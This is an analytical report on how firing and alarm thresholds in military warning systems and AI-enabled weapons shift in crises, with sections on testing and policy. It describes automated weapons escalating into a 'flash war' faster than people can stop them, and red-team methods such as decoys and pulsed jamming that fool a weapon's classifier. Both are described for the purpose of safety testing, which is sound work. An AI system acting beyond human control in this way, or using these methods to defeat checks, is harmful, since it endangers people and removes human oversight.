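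No published account mentions a numerical score, and a chatbot does not necessarily give one. The people who judged the report strong enough to send a boarding party set the threshold. Unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, they seem to have had time to ask where the report came from. A label saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have prompted them to ask before any aircraft took off. Officials told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking AI-generated information.

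The story comes only from CNN, which relied on unnamed sources, and later articles repeat its reporting without confirming it. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion, and nobody knows how China would have reacted to a boarding. The sequence of errors is better supported than its possible consequences, because several sources described how far the preparations had gone.

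Whoever stopped the operation went back to the evidence behind the report, as officers had done in 1979 and 1980 when they checked the sensors themselves instead of relying on NORAD's display. The 1979 check took less than six minutes because direct lines from the satellites and radars were already in place. The readers of the ship report apparently had no direct access to the manifest, so someone first had to think of asking for it.

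## How thresholds react to crises and to each other

NORAD's false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were easier to dismiss because few officers expected an attack at the time. During a crisis, officers have good reason to believe the same display more readily and to act on weaker evidence. This leads to more false alarms when a mistake could do the most harm. If the other side can see the officers' reactions, it may become more nervous too.

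### How much a crisis moves the threshold

The optimal-threshold formula includes the base rate *p*, so expecting an attack lowers the best threshold even if the sensors and the costs of error stay the same. In the bell-curve system, with harmless scores centred on 0 and attack scores on 5, and with a miss and a false alarm equally bad, the best threshold is

*t* = 2.5 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/5.

The threshold *t* is 4.34 if one object in 10,000 is an attack, and 3.42 if one in 100 is. The lower threshold raises the share of attacks detected from 74% to 94%, but it also raises false alarms from 7 to 314 per million harmless objects, or about 44 times as many. Weighing missed attacks and false alarms differently would move both thresholds by the same amount.

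The lower threshold is better only if attacks really have become more common. The table counts misses and false alarms together, per million objects.

| Actual share of attacks | Errors with threshold 4.34 | Errors with threshold 3.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 33 | 320 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,560 | 880 |

A commander who wrongly believes there is a crisis makes about ten times as many errors as necessary. One who overlooks a real crisis makes about three times as many as necessary, but the number of extra errors is far larger, so a cautious commander may prefer to lower the threshold. Operators cannot tell from an alarm which situation they are in. At a threshold of 3.42, 97% of alarms are real if one object in 100 is an attack, but only 23% are real if the rate is still one in 10,000.

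Fear can lower the threshold a second time if commanders also come to think a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The best threshold then falls to 2.96, and false alarms are about 220 times as frequent as in peacetime.

Expecting an attack can also have the same effect as a warning. Suppose a sensor raises the alarm in 99% of attacks and in 1% of quiet periods. Officers who start with a probability of one in 10,000 should put the probability of an attack at about 1% after one warning and 50% after two independent ones. Officers who start at one in 100 reach 50% after the first warning and 99% after the second. This reasoning is correct only if their initial expectation comes from other evidence. If it came from an earlier warning by the same system, they are counting that warning twice. The Tor operator who shot down flight 752 may have been in this position, since the air-defence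 network had already reported cruise missiles several times that night.

### Three F-15s over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived.

Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly hit three US F-15s during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to the US Central Command press release *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). The command said that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident and that the cause was under investigation. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026, updated 5 October) lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire. Neither document identifies the weapon or explains the mistake.

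Journalists have reported more details from unnamed sources. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* said that investigators at first suspected ground-based missiles but later suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported that a single F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* found this plausible given the damage to one of the jets, but could not confirm it.

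The evidence that a raised alert contributed also comes from the press. On 1 March an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a command post in the Kuwaiti port of Shuaiba. The Journal's source said that Kuwaiti forces were already on edge when their radar detected jets flying towards them, and that they fired. This account fits the calculation above, but it does not show that the drone strike caused the error, because Kuwait was under real attack and its forces would have had reason to lower their thresholds even without the deaths at Shuaiba.

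However, a drone strike is better evidence of further drones than of hostile fighters. The base rate in the formula has to be the share of attackers among objects of the same kind, and many friendly fighters were in the air. The American commander said on 3 March that 200 fighters had taken part in the operation and had carried out 2,000 strikes. CENTCOM said Iranian aircraft were also attacking but didn't say how many, so the base rate for fighters is unknown.

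A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot should first challenge an unknown aircraft electronically and, if it does not answer, fly close enough to look. He found it hard to see how anyone could mistake an F-15E for an Iranian aircraft. Because all six crew members survived, he guessed that heat-seeking missiles with small warheads had hit the jets from behind. This is hard to reconcile with the Journal's account that the jets were flying towards the people who shot at them, unless the aircraft had turned or passed one another first. It is also unclear whether the F-15s had their identification equipment switched on.

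There is also no public evidence that AI was involved. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* raises the possibility that a crew, its software or both failed to recognise the jets' identification signals, but does not establish it. On 24 September, the Brazilian aviation journalist Valduga (2026) wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification.

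If one pilot did shoot down all three jets, the losses probably came from one mistake rather than three. Someone who has decided that a formation is hostile tends to judge every aircraft in it the same way.

### When one side's alarm raises the other's alert

Two opposing sides can each be in the position of the Kuwaitis, and each can make the other more nervous. An alarm affects the other side only if it leads to actions that side can see. In November 1979, an alarm led at least ten American fighters to take off, and in June 1980, another led bomber crews to start their engines. An opponent who notices such preparations has reason to expect an attack and to lower its own threshold.

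A simple model with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Each side has ten false alarms a year, at random times. When one side has an alarm, the other sees it immediately and raises its own sensitivity for an hour. During that hour, its false alarms are 44 times as frequent, as in the crisis calculation. The two sides' errors are otherwise independent.

Without the link, the second side has a 1 in 876 chance of a false alarm in any given hour. The first side has ten alarms a year, so an alarm on the second side would follow one of them within an hour about once in 88 years. With the link, the chance of a false alarm on the second side in the hour after one on the first rises to about 1 in 20, and such a pair occurs about once in two years. A third alarm, back on the first side within another hour, would occur about once in 40 years with the link and once in 77,000 years without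 it.

Whether such a chain dies out depends on how many further alarms each alarm sets off on average. That number is the normal rate of false alarms multiplied by the increase in sensitivity and by how long the increase lasts, so the length of a raised alert matters as much as how sensitive it makes the system. In the example, which has a one-hour alert, the number is 10 × 44 × 1/8,760, or about 0.05, so most alarms set off no others. If each side stayed on raised sensitivity for a day, it would be about 1.2, and alarms could keep both sides on alert for a long time. If each side dismissed its alarm and visibly stood down within six minutes, the second side would have an alarm during those minutes only about once in 20 years.

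The model leaves out a good deal. A solar storm could disturb both sides' radars at once, which would make paired alarms more common even without any link. But an opponent may not notice a brief alert, or may recognise it as an exercise, and an alarm usually leads to a conference call rather than an attack.

The link also makes evidence easier to misread. Suppose officers put their bombers on alert after a false alarm and then see the enemy's bombers take off. If an enemy planning an attack would launch its bombers 90% of the time, and an enemy frightened by the alert would do so 80% of the time, the takeoff has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 and should barely change the officers' estimate of whether an attack is coming. But officers who forget that their own alert may have caused the takeoff could compare it with an ordinary day, when bombers rarely take off, and treat it as near-proof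 of an attack.

### Models of accidental nuclear war

Researchers have tried to quantify the whole path from false alarm to nuclear war. In *False Alarms, True Dangers*, Barrett calls a conflict inadvertent if it begins when one country mistakes an event, such as an exercise, the weather or a malfunction, for a sign of an attack or a provocation. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled this risk for the United States and Russia with two standard engineering tools, a fault tree and a Poisson process. A fault tree breaks an accident down into the combinations of events that could cause it. A Poisson process describes events that happen at random but at a steady average rate, like the false alarms in the example above.

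The inputs come from public information about warning systems and past near misses. They include the probability of a crisis between the two countries, the rate of false alarms, and the probabilities of different responses by leaders.

An invented example shows how such inputs combine. Suppose that serious false alarms happen twice a year and that the two countries are in crisis 2% of the time. Leaders would launch on a false alarm once in 1,000 cases during a crisis and once in a million otherwise. The yearly risk of war is then

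2 × (0.02 × 0.001 + 0.98 × 0.000001),

or about one in 24,000. Some 95% of it falls in the 2% of the time when there is a crisis. If false alarms are also 44 times as frequent during a crisis, the yearly risk rises to about one in 570. A model that uses a single average rate of false alarms for calm and crisis alike would miss most of the danger.

The accuracy of the answer also depends on a guess about how often leaders would launch in response to a crisis alarm. If they would launch after one in 100 such alarms instead of one in 1,000, the risk is almost ten times as high, and there is no record of past launches to show which figure is closer.

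According to a summary by their Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Barrett and colleagues tested two ways of reducing the risk of inadvertent war. One would affect how leaders judge whether the first sign of a submarine-launched attack is real. The other is to lower the alert level part of the time, so that leaders are less likely to mistake an odd event for an attack. Both reduced the modelled risk. The summary cautions that any decision to adopt them should wait for an assessment of how they would affect other risks, including that of deliberate war. A lower alert level raises the threshold for treating an event as an attack, so leaders would be more likely to miss a real one, and an enemy might try to exploit that.

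Barrett and colleagues, in their *Appendix and Supplement*, concede that there is little public data on how often officers have held the higher-level alert conferences. They also assume that the systems and procedures they describe have been in use since about 1975, but the United States changed its equipment and procedures after the alarms of 1979 and 1980. A rate of serious alarms that includes the years before those changes may therefore be too high for later years.

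A more recent model starts from a small war instead of a false alarm. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, multiply the rate of such wars by the chance that great powers join opposing sides, the chance that the conflict then escalates, and the chance that nobody defuses it. They judge it somewhat likely that proxy wars will add to the risk of great-power war as AI advances, partly because machines would leave less time to decide. They don't quantify the overall risk, and they say their judgements concern the direction of change, not its size. The model is useful for identifying points where someone could intervene to prevent a great-power war, but it can't establish whether the danger is large.

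### The flash-war argument

In these models people still decide whether to fight. The American defence analyst Paul Scharre is the best-known source of the warning that machines could start a "flash war" before people had decided anything. The name recalls the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when an index of leading American shares fell by about 9% at its lowest point, much of that within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. Automated trading programs had made the fall worse by reacting to one another's sales. The military version of the argument has five premises:

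1. Both sides let weapons fire without waiting for a person to approve each shot.
2. An automatic response by one side looks like an attack to the other side's machines, which respond in turn.
3. The exchange runs faster than people can understand and stop it.
4. Neither side can rule out such an exchange by testing, because no state will show its enemy the software.
5. By the time people regain control, the damage is so great that leaders feel they have to go on fighting.

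In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) measures a system's "damage potential" by how much harm it could do between the start of a failure and the moment a person corrects it. Even an operator who is supervising a weapon needs time to notice a failure and work out what to do, and the order to stop may arrive late. In the worst case, Scharre writes, a weapon could keep firing at the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and other weapons of the same type might fail in the same way at the same time. He also argues that a complex system can interact with its surroundings, which may include an enemy's secret software, in too many ways for anyone to test them all.

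A fast exchange grows only if each response provokes more than one further response on average. Suppose the machines exchange fire every two seconds and people need a minute to stop them, which allows 30 rounds. If each shot provokes an average of 0.8 shots in return, one mistaken shot leads to an average total of no more than five, including the first. If each provokes 1.2, the total is about 1,400, provided the launchers hold that many missiles. Speed determines only how far the exchange gets before anyone can intervene.

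Whether two automated systems trigger each other depends largely on the weapons. An interceptor that hits an incoming rocket threatens nobody else, so two purely defensive systems give each other little to react to. A weapon that automatically returns fire at the source of a shot is far more dangerous, because its shots can trigger a similar weapon on the other side. When Iron Dome fired at gunfire in 2018, humans ordered the Israeli shelling that followed about two hours later.

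War differs from the stock market here in ways that make war look safer. Trading programs all respond to the same prices, which change within a fraction of a second. But missiles and aircraft take minutes to arrive, and many weapons detect only what comes near them. A firm's program can also keep trading without approval, while a battery commander who has fired in self-defence usually needs orders from above to attack anything further away.

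In other ways the comparison makes war look too safe. In 2010 a futures exchange automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. The stock exchanges later cancelled trades made at the most absurd prices. Two enemies have no shared authority that could pause both sides' weapons at once, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Low share prices also attract buyers, who push them up again. Losing an airfield doesn't give a country a similar reason to stop fighting, though fear of a larger war may give it one.

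Scharre describes a person who must approve each shot as a natural fail-safe, because that person can stop a failing weapon before it does more damage, but he adds that people make mistakes too. If the press accounts of Kuwait are right, a human pilot fired three times at friendly aircraft, so the safeguard failed to limit the damage to one jet. Still, a pilot who makes such a mistake can learn of it and stop, and the error does not spread to every other pilot as a fault in a shared program would.

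Nobody has documented a flash war. This is weak evidence either way, because the argument depends on opposing forces having given machines the authority to fire, and few have done so yet. The conditions for a flash war probably don't hold for today's air defences, which mostly wait for something to approach. They could hold for large groups of armed drones that face each other at close range with orders to return fire.

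### Why most false alarms go no further

False alarms have been common, and none has led to a nuclear war, but the risk this record implies depends on which alarms are counted. Hart and Goldwater counted roughly 3,850 missile display conferences. If each had the same independent chance of ending in war, a chance above about 1 in 1,300 is unlikely, because at that level there would have been a 95% probability of at least one war. But most of those conferences were routine. If only the four that led to a threat assessment conference are counted, the same reasoning rules out only chances above 53%. Four cases are far too few to show by counting that the risk is low, and they are even weaker evidence about alarms during a real crisis.

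Kempkey and colleagues make a similar point about proxy wars. No Cold War proxy war grew into a war between great powers, which they attribute to successful crisis management rather than low risk. Leaders had hours to decide, ways to talk to each other and a shared sense of which steps might bring nuclear weapons into play. The researchers expect AI to weaken some of these protections, but they also think it might help leaders manage a crisis.

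The details of each case are better evidence than the count. The NORAD alarms and the Norwegian rocket alarm ended because somebody had time to check and a source of evidence that the original error had not affected. A state can preserve both in a crisis by keeping its first reactions reversible, telling the other side that an alarm was false, and letting a raised alert lapse unless an officer renews it. Kuwait could not simply pause its air defences while missiles and drones were coming in, but it could have required stronger evidence for firing at a fighter than for firing at a drone.

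Better sensors help too, and they help most in a crisis. If engineers doubled the distance between harmless and attack scores in the bell-curve system from 5 to 10, the same rise in the expected share of attacks would lower the best threshold by 0.46 instead of 0.92. False alarms would still become about 15 times as frequent, but they would rise only from fewer than two per billion harmless objects to about 24. With evidence that clear, the commander's fear matters much less. The gain does not extend to sensor faults, and a government that trusts its new sensors may use them to justify a shorter deadline.

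## How thresholds can be tested

A commander who lowers a threshold in a crisis needs to know beforehand how many more attacks the system will detect and how many more harmless objects it will fire at. A test at a single setting cannot show this, so testers have to vary the threshold and record detected attacks, false alarms and engagements at each setting.

### Sensitivity curves

In a hypothetical example with invented results, a gun guards an airbase against small drones. A classifier turns radar and camera data into a score between 0 and 1, and the manufacturer recommends a threshold of 0.95. Testers fly 300 target drones at the gun. They also run unloaded guns at ten bases for five months and collect scores for 600,000 harmless objects in ordinary traffic, mostly birds. Finally, they stage a mass attack with 200 friendly drones among the attackers. During this test, the gun is in veto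 mode and its shots are simulated.

| Threshold | Target drones detected, out of 300 | False alarms among 600,000 harmless objects | Friendly drones fired at, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 262 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 284 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 291 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.85 | 295 | 75 | 31 |
| 0.80 | 297 | 310 | 58 |

A sensitivity curve plots one of these columns against the threshold. The receiver operating characteristic curve has no axis for the threshold, so it does not show how much a small change in the threshold affects the system's performance. Engineers usually plot false alarms on a logarithmic scale because the numbers vary widely.

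Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 catches seven more target drones but raises the number of false alarms from one to 12. The size of that increase is uncertain because there was only one false alarm at 0.95, but the steep rise continues at lower thresholds, where there are enough false alarms for a more reliable estimate. Because the rise is so steep, small, unplanned changes in the scores will matter too. If snow, a dirty lens or a software update raises the scores of harmless objects by 0.05, a gun set at 0.95 will produce as many false alarms as one set at 0.90 did in the test.

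The engagement column jumps between 0.90 and 0.85 for a different reason. At 0.85 the alarms came faster than the operator could veto them. Testers can calculate the number of false alarms at any threshold from the recorded scores, but they have to repeat the exercise to find the number of engagements, because people behave differently when their screens show more alarms.

A flat stretch can also be a bad sign. At a threshold of 0.98, the gun still fired at the same five friendly drones as at 0.95, because their identification transmitters were broken and they scored like attackers.

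### How many trials it takes

If each independent trial has a probability *p* of a false engagement, the chance of *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, testers need enough clean trials that a system with exactly that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them. This gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

Showing with 95% confidence that the rate of false engagements is below one in a million requires about three million trials without a false engagement. At one trial a minute, day and night, these would take 5.7 years. If one false engagement occurs, the number of trials needed rises to about 4.7 million. At the same confidence level, 300 trials without a false engagement show only that the rate is below 1%.

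A system that meets the requirement can easily fail such a test. If its true rate of false engagements is one in two million trials, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing three million trials without one. Testing is much better at identifying bad systems. If the true rate is 1%, 300 trials will produce at least one false engagement about 95% of the time.

The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Testing on a thousand birds from one flock on one foggy morning is closer to one independent trial than to a thousand. Strictly, the count of trials starts again whenever engineers update the classifier.

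NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it can take to observe a rare failure in testing. They considered software, such as an aircraft's flight controls, that is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait over a million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

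Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut called a reliability growth model. Engineers fix each bug as it appears, record how the failure rate falls and project the trend forward. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, it would need 23 fixes to become reliable enough, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Running tests faster than real time helps mainly with programs that receive few inputs, unlike most real-time systems. Testers must also check whether each answer was right, which can take longer than running the program.

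These results concern failure rates below about one per ten million hours, and a weapon may have a looser requirement. If one false engagement in 100,000 hours is tolerable, 100 guns could demonstrate that rate by running for 125 days without a false engagement. Ashmore (2014), of the British defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ordinary testing can therefore support a claim of moderate reliability, but not a claim that a weapon will almost never fire at the wrong object.

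### Getting more out of fewer trials

Engineers can focus a simulation on the rare cases that cause false alarms. In the bell-curve system, where harmless scores are centred on 0, a threshold of 4.75 gives one false alarm per million objects, so 10,000 ordinary simulated objects would almost certainly produce none. A method called importance sampling draws the scores from a curve centred on 4.75 instead, so that about half pass the threshold. Each passing score is then given a weight, which is the height of the true curve at that score divided by the height of the shifted one. The average weight, counting scores that fail as zero, is an estimate of the true false-alarm rate. With 10,000 simulated objects, the typical error is about 2%. Ordinary simulation would need almost two billion objects to be as precise. For a real weapon, engineers would shift conditions such as fog or the size of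 birds rather than the scores.

A precise false-alarm estimate from simulation is misleading if the simulated curve of scores is wrong. If real scores spread 10% more widely than the engineers assumed, the true false-alarm rate is about eight times their estimate, and running more simulations won't reveal the error. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, says in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible". It wants testers to compare simulated predictions statistically with physical test results. That comparison is weakest for extreme conditions, because live tests include so few of them.

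Testers can replay past incidents instead of inventing data. They feed recorded sensor data into a new system and check whether it would repeat the old mistake, for example by launching at the gunfire near Zikim. But passing 50 replays shows at best that the system fails in fewer than about 6% of incidents like them, and developers who know the recordings can tune the system to pass. Recordings also can't show how people would have responded if the system had acted differently, such as what an aircraft's crew would have replied to a second challenge.

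Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault, such as the 105-degree error in radar bearings on the Tor that shot down flight 752. It measures *q*, the probability that a fault pushes the score over the threshold. The probability that the fault occurs, *f*, has to come from maintenance records. Faults can also combine, as they did on the Gettysburg. Twenty possible faults make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, so testers can rarely try every combination on real equipment. They also cannot inject a fault that nobody has thought of.

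Red teams, groups that play the enemy, look for unexpected failures. In his Modern War Institute article, Oktenli wants them to do more than fool the classifier. They should also plot what the weapon is permitted to do throughout an attack, and check whether pulses of interference can switch that permission on and off or whether old evidence survives a software change. A red team chooses attacks it expects to work, so its success rate is a poor guide to how often the weapon will fail in service. Finding no failures doesn't prove there are none, because the team may have lacked time or imagination.

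In shadow operation, the system monitors a real site with its weapon disconnected and records what it would have fired at. The testers of the invented gun collected their 600,000 harmless objects this way. At 4,000 a day, they would need about two years to reach three million. They should record every score, not only the alarms, so that they can draw the whole false-alarm curve.

Shadow operation provides real birds, weather and interference but hardly any real attacks, so it provides almost no evidence of how often the system would miss one. Testers also have to find out what each object was, and if they drop the objects they can't identify, they may discard the hardest cases. Five months of peace may also pass without jamming or snow, and because the gun is disconnected, its camera never has to see through the smoke and debris that firing produces.

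### A test plan for the counter-drone gun

Each method covers some of the gaps in the others, so a sensible plan combines them. Before the first trial, the testers of the invented gun freeze the software version and write down the pass criteria, so that nobody can later pick whichever threshold looked best in the results.

| Test | What testers vary | What they record | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
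| Live flights | Five thresholds; day, night and rain | Hits and misses among 300 target drones | At most 20 misses at 0.95 |
| Shadow operation | Ten bases | Scores of 600,000 harmless objects | At most one false alarm at 0.95 and six at 0.90 |
| Crew exercise | Five thresholds; human approval and veto mode | Simulated shots at 200 friendly drones | At 0.95, no shot at a friendly drone with a working transmitter |
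| Replay and simulation | Past incidents; rare weather and bird flocks | Alarms and estimated false-alarm rate | No repeat of a past error; estimate below one in 100,000 at 0.95 |
| Fault injection | Five faults, singly and in pairs, at five thresholds | Shots, and time until the gun loses permission to fire | Permission gone within two seconds; no shot at a harmless object |
| Red team | Decoys, disguised drones and pulsed jamming | Permission to fire, second by second | Permission never returns before the recovery rule allows it |

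The five faults are a radar bearing error, a blurred camera, a failed identification receiver, data that arrive three seconds late, and a wrong clock shared by the radar and the camera. Testing each fault alone and in every pair gives 15 combinations, or 75 cases across the five thresholds. The wrong clock is the most important fault for judging the gun's second checks, because it can cause errors in both sensors at once.

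If the gun misses no more than 20 drones in 300 flights, testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of similar drones. One false alarm among 600,000 independent objects gives the same confidence that the false alarm rate is below one in 100,000. The limit of six false alarms at a threshold of 0.90 tests how sharply false alarms increase as the threshold is lowered. If the gun meets this limit, its scores can drift by 0.05 without the observed rate rising above one in 100,000.

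In the invented results, the gun passes on both misses (16) and false alarms (one) at a threshold of 0.95. It also passes the veto-mode exercise, because all five friendly drones it fired at had broken transmitters. But it fails on steepness, with 12 false alarms at 0.90 instead of six. A manufacturer who tested only at 0.95 would not have found this failure. Raising the threshold to 0.98 doesn't solve the problem, because the gun then misses 38 drones. The engineers need a better camera or another source of evidence to separate birds from drones more clearly. They could also add a monitor that withdraws permission to fire when the scores of known harmless objects start to rise.

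Even a gun that passed every test might be unsafe if left permanently in veto mode. With 400 objects a day at each base, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 means one false alarm per base every 250 days on average. That is tolerable when a person must approve each shot, but the base commander has good reason to allow veto mode only during a mass attack.

### What official guidance requires

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for operational testing, which means trials under realistic conditions before and after a system enters service. Testers must have an independent set of data, never shared with the developers, that includes unfamiliar examples and possibly erroneous inputs. They must evaluate the consequences of errors, use simulation to explore failures and degraded states, and plan tests of "infrequent and dangerous conditions". After a system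 enters service, they must support monitoring and the timely detection of changes in its data. The manual covers learned classifiers but excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

Test strategies must also include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are right, recall is the share of real threats detected, and precision is what earlier sections called predictive value. All three change with the threshold, and accuracy and precision also depend on the mix of objects in the test. If half the test objects are threats, precision will be far higher in the test than in use, where threats are rare. Accuracy can be high even when a system is useless. If one object in 10,000 is a threat, a system that classifies every object as harmless is 99.99% accurate.

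The manual does not use the word "threshold" or require testers to report results at more than one setting. Test strategies must explain how testers will derive additional measures for each system's mission, and these could include a sensitivity curve. The manual would therefore allow a programme to carry out the whole plan for the invented gun. It would also allow the programme to report only single figures for accuracy, precision and recall at a threshold of 0.95, which would not reveal the steep curve.

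British policy is similar. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), teams must set performance targets and show that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. They must test the system across the conditions it is designed for, including boundary conditions and realistic edge cases, and show that it behaves safely outside those conditions. After an update, they must test old behaviour as well as new, which would help catch a threshold that no longer suits the system's scores. But JSP 936 uses "thresholds" only for the limits that determine which projects need higher approval. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to applying the British policy, discusses "thresholds for reliability", but these are minimum standards of performance, not the score at which a weapon fires.

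A cover note to JSP 936 describes the policy as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. The Ministry of Defence reported in November 2024 that a NATO review board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, but gave no details of the tests the standard would require.

### Whether the testing gets done

Published assessments of testing practice are less reassuring than the rules. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that the methods and tools for testing AI are still emerging. The European Defence Agency warns that developers typically train and test models on only a few curated datasets, isolated from real conditions and the larger system. The American think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in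 operations, and recommends revising the measures as testing proceeds.

In the United States, DOT&E has also lost most of its staff. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 after Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation in May 2025, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026), which cites Congress's audit office, the GAO. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The auditors said the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

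Fast-track programmes, which skip some of the usual steps to get weapons into service sooner, receive little of this oversight. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 were on DOT&E's oversight list, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The audit suggested that Congress consider whether to require such oversight explicitly.

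The audit covered weapons in general, so it does not show that anyone has tested an AI-enabled weapon badly. The armed services also run their own tests, and the list includes only what DOT&E oversees. Still, testing five thresholds instead of one means repeating the crew exercises and fault trials, and DOT&E is less able to insist on this repetition with a quarter of its former posts.

DOT&E defends having testers join a programme earlier and reuse data from its whole life instead of repeating separate trials. This could suit threshold testing, since a developer's logs may already contain the scores needed to plot a false-alarm curve. DOT&E also says it will overhaul its test manuals, and GAO reports that the Pentagon plans to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of 2026. These revisions would be an opportunity to require results at several thresholds.

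## Who sets thresholds and what rules apply

Results at several thresholds are useful only if someone has the authority to choose which threshold to use. Several people usually share that choice, sometimes years apart, and few of them would say they were deciding when to use force.

### From the designer to the operator

Designers, military staffs and commanders all make their decisions before the operator, who has the least time. Designers decide what evidence goes into the score, set a default threshold and determine how far anyone can move it later. Military staffs then write the criteria for each class of target, such as the "very broad" description of an anti-radiation missile that a Tornado jet also fit. Commanders adjust the settings to the alert state, as the Israeli air force did with Iron Dome in 2018 and NORAD did with its velocity gates in 2023.

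Rules of engagement are orders that specify when forces may fire. The American standing rules allow a unit to defend itself against a hostile act or hostile intent, a test the Lake Huron object did not meet. Radar cannot measure intent, so someone has to define it by speed, height and direction. The crew that shot down the Tornado obeyed their rules, but other people had decided beforehand which tracks the computer would label as missiles.

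Responsibility is hard to assign when so many people each do a part. The international lawyer Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that weapons do not decide anything, because they carry out targeting rules that people programmed. In his view, whoever determined which kinds of people and objects the machine will target has decided to kill. Setting a threshold is a further decision, about how much evidence is needed to classify an object as one of those kinds. Two weapons with the same list of targets can therefore differ greatly in how often they fire when no target is there.

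Suppliers have tried to set limits too. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026. The company had rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, report that the president then told agencies in a June memorandum to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. The Anthropic dispute was about permitted uses, but the government would presumably object in the same way to a supplier that refused to let it lower a threshold.

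### A value judgement inside a technical setting

Every threshold implies a level of certainty. Let *P* be the probability that an object is a real threat once the sensor evidence is in, with *A* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, as before. Firing is the better choice when *M* × *P* exceeds *A* × (1 − *P*), which rearranges to

*P* > *A* / (*A* + *M*).

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the weapon should fire at anything more likely than not to be a threat. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the weapon should fire only when the target is at least 90% likely to be a threat. If a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, a probability of about 1% is enough. That threshold may be sensible for an interceptor that blows up harmlessly when there is no rocket to hit, but for a missile aimed at aircraft, it means accepting that about 99 of every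 100 targets that barely meet it are not enemies.

An engineer can change the effective firing threshold without anyone realizing it, including the engineer. Suppose a team has few recorded missiles to train a classifier on, and counts each missed missile as ten times as bad as a false alarm so that the classifier doesn't overlook them. This common technique raises the classifier's scores. With ideal training, an object that scores 0.5 then has only a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of being a missile. If a commander sets the threshold at 0.5, the weapon will fire at such objects, though the commander may believe that it fires only when a missile is more likely than not.

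Engineers make a similar choice when they configure a constant-false-alarm-rate radar. By setting the false-alarm rate, for example at one in a million, an engineer decides how many false alarms are tolerable, usually without knowing whether an alarm will alert an operator or launch a missile.

### What the law of war requires

Autonomous weapons are already subject to international humanitarian law, which governs fighting. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) lists the main duties: distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions to protect them. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these duties most fully. Under it, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target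 isn't. In case of doubt, they must treat a person as a civilian and presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not helping the enemy's war effort.

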